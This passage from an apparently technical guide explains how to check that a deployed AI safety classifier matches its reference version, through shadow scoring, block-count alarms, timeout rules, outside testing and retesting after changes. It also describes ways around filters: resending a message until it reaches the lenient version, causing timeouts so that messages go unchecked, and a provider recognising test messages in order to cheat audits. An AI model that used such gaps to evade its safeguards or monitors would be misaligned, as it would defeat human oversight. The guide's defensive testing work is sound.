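In the 1% stage, having the old version score the new version's messages in the background reveals more than comparing block rates between users of the two versions. Suppose the old version blocks 0.5% of messages and the new version receives 100,000 messages in a day. The new version should block about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. An alert that requires a difference of three standard deviations would miss any change smaller than about 67 blocks, or 13%. It would also miss a loss of 40 correct blocks if the new version added 40 wrong ones. Background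 scoring would show all 80 changed decisions.

The software should assign each account, rather than each message, to a version of the filter. Otherwise an attacker can resend a message until it reaches the version that allows it. At the 1% stage, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of reaching the new version at least once. Someone with many accounts can still do this, which is a reason to keep the stage short.

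The team should write down in advance which results will stop the release. One is a flip rate above the promised limit. Another might be a single message that should have been blocked by a wide margin but got through, since rounding can't easily explain that and it may be the first sign of a missing step. The old version has to stay loaded on enough servers to take back all the traffic within minutes.

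### Alarms on scores and blocks

Between releases, a program can watch the scores and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. A common measure of such change in credit scoring is the population stability index. It divides the scores into bins and adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b) over the bins, where a is a bin's share of scores today and b is its usual share. Analysts commonly read a total below 0.1 as no meaningful change.

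| Score | Usual share | Share today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 98% | 98.5% | 0.00003 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| above 0.6 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0035 |

In this invented case, half of the high-scoring messages have disappeared, yet the index is only 0.0035, which counts as no change under the usual rule. The index suits scores that are spread out, but a safety filter gives nearly all messages low scores, and the important messages are the few with high scores. It is better to count those high-scoring messages directly, separately for each route and language, and to take the normal range from the same weekday in past weeks.

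A block count of zero should have its own alarm. If a route handles 400,000 messages a day and the filter normally blocks one in 2,000, the filter blocks about eight messages an hour. With steady traffic, an hour with no blocks would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 hours.

Neither alarm would have detected Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers had been missing from the feedback platforms since the company first deployed them. The normal number of blocks there was zero, so there was no drop to detect. An alarm that detects changes needs a baseline that someone has checked by other means.

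The same thing can happen to other kinds of filters. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a filter that should have removed certain transcripts of misbehaving models from its training data. The filter was misconfigured and let them through for several model generations "without anyone noticing". Anthropic discovered this while investigating a recent model's behaviour. Planting a few documents that the filter should remove, then checking whether it had removed them, would have revealed the fault much earlier.

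When an alarm goes off, the team has to find out whether the filter or the traffic changed. They can usually tell by comparing the deployed scores with the reference's scores from the shadow run. If both shifted in the same way, the traffic has changed, perhaps because of a news event or a wave of attacks. If only the deployed scores shifted, the filter or something that prepares its input has changed.

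### When the filter doesn't answer in time

A deployed filter usually has a time limit, say 300 milliseconds, and the surrounding program needs a rule for handling requests that exceed it. The reference can run on a research machine without a time limit, so it doesn't include this rule. An equivalence test that waits for both versions to finish therefore never runs the timeout code.

If the program forwards requests that time out, every one that the reference would have blocked becomes a flip. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and 0.1% of them exceed the time limit. If timeouts are random and one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about one of the 10,000 unchecked requests would be harmful. But attackers can cause timeouts with very long messages or with strings that make a regular expression slow, and then every unchecked request they send may be harmful.

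Returning an error instead protects against this but turns away about 10,000 mostly harmless requests a day. That number can jump suddenly because an overloaded server delays everyone at once. A compromise is to try a second server and return an error only if that fails too. For the most serious types of harm, an error seems clearly better. Anthropic drew the same distinction in its 2025 footnote about outages in which the model answers.

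The team can test the rule, whatever it is, by deliberately slowing down a filter server and sending messages that the reference blocks. The test should also stop the server in the middle of a request, make it return an empty reply, and make it return "not a number". The log needs a separate entry for "no verdict". If the software records these cases as "allow", the number of verdicts will match the number of replies, and the team won't notice the failures.

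### Testing a filter from outside

Customers and regulators often can't inspect the servers. They can still compare a hosted filter with its reference if they can run the reference themselves, for example when the filter is an open model that another company hosts. How much they learn from each request depends on what the provider returns.

When the filter returns only a verdict, most requests are almost uninformative, because both versions give the same verdict on clearly harmless messages such as a request for a soup recipe. The tester should instead score a large collection of messages on the reference and send those near the threshold to the deployed filter. Suppose 1,000 messages have reference scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the provider has moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 without announcing it. The verdicts differ on about 250 of them. On ordinary traffic with the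 score density from the quantization example, the same change would alter the verdict on only two or three messages in 1,000.

The tester should first set aside any messages on which the reference's own verdict is unstable. The direction of the remaining flips is a clue to the cause. A raised threshold can only change blocked messages to allowed ones, while quantization noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would flip about 80 of the 1,000 messages, roughly half in each direction.

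If the provider also returns the score, every message is informative, including easy ones. A few dozen messages are enough to reveal a constant shift of 0.01, even if the provider rounds scores to two decimals.

A filter that writes out its reasoning gives the tester more to compare. If it always chooses the most probable token, the tester can give the reference the hosted filter's text and check, at each position, whether the reference would have chosen the same next token or one nearly tied with it. A 500-token reply allows 500 checks. Because the reference always continues from the hosted text, an early difference doesn't spoil the later comparisons, as it would if each version generated its own text.

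If the filter picks its words partly at random, the tester can send the same message to both versions many times and compare how often each verdict appears. For example, if the reference answers "unsafe" 70% of the time and the hosted version 60%, the tester needs about 470 answers from each for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the provider returns | What the tester compares | Use on a filter that returns only a verdict |
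|---|---|---|
| Verdict, always the same for a given message | Verdicts on messages near the threshold | Yes |
| Score | Size and direction of the differences | No |
| Text made of the most probable tokens | Each token with the reference's choice | No |
| Randomly varying answers | How often each answer appears | Only if the verdict itself varies |

A provider that wants to cheat could defeat all these tests by using software to recognise the test messages and send them to the true reference. Testers make this harder by using ordinary accounts, spreading the requests over weeks and writing new messages each time. They should get permission first if the messages are harmful, or the provider may close the accounts.

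Many companies keep their filters secret, so outsiders have no reference specification. They can still send the same message through the provider's app, its API and a partner's cloud service, and check the verdicts against each other. If the verdicts differ, at least one route departs from what the provider intended, unless the provider has announced different rules for different routes. Agreement is weaker evidence that the filter works as intended, because all the routes may share a fault.

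### Changes that reopen the claim

An equivalence claim holds only for the two versions compared and, if it gives a flip rate, for a particular population of messages. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its safeguards before deploying a significantly different model, putting an existing model on a new product surface, or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Those triggers are sensible for safeguards as a whole, but an equivalence claim needs to be rechecked after smaller changes too.

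| Change | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, including a new quantized file | All tests of scores and verdicts, in each language |
| Tokenizer, text clean-up or version of the programming language | Exact comparison of tokens, then tests of verdicts |
| Template, policy text or threshold | Approval of a new reference, then all tests of verdicts |
| Inference engine, chip, number format, cache format or batch size | Comparison of scores, and of verdicts near the threshold |
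| New route, account type or flag | Fixed test messages and the count of verdicts on that route |
| Time limit or default verdict | Tests with a slow or broken filter |
| New mix of users, languages or attacks | Flip rate on current traffic, even though the filter is the same |

Changes to the reference are common. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block more borderline requests than they did for earlier models. Later, Anthropic revised the rules for biology, retrained the classifier and verified that it still generally caught harmful content while allowing more benign requests. That check measured quality rather than agreement with the old classifier. Anthropic wanted different verdicts, so a low flip rate between the two classifiers would have been a sign of failure. After the change, any port or compressed copy of the old classifier no longer had a current reference.

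A retrained filter can catch more attacks overall and still miss some that the old one caught. On a set of attacks from a bug bounty programme, Anthropic found that an earlier classifier system caught 93.1% and the 2025 release candidate 98.3%. The two systems must have disagreed on between 5.2% and 8.6% of the attacks. At the upper end of that range, the new system would have missed 1.7% of the attacks, all of which the old one had caught. Anthropic acknowledged that its large red-teaming exercises had tested earlier classifiers and that the ones in production were smaller.

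Rapid retraining makes a filter harder to check in production. Anthropic reports that it can respond to a jailbreak by creating a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it in another one to two hours, although deploying it can take days. In one trial, this kind of retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

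At 100 comparisons a second, the 8,700 pairs for an accuracy test take under two minutes, which fits that schedule. The three million comparisons needed to show a flip rate below one in a million take more than eight hours. In an emergency, a team could reasonably release the new version after the short test, make only the weaker claim that test supports, and gather the rest of the evidence from shadow runs.

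Some changes happen without the team choosing them, such as when a cloud company replaces its chips or a library updates automatically. The hashes and hourly test messages will catch many of these, but the team should also repeat the full comparison on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's plan called for reassessing its safeguards at least once a year, but the gap on the feedback platforms opened and closed within eleven months, so a yearly check could have missed it.
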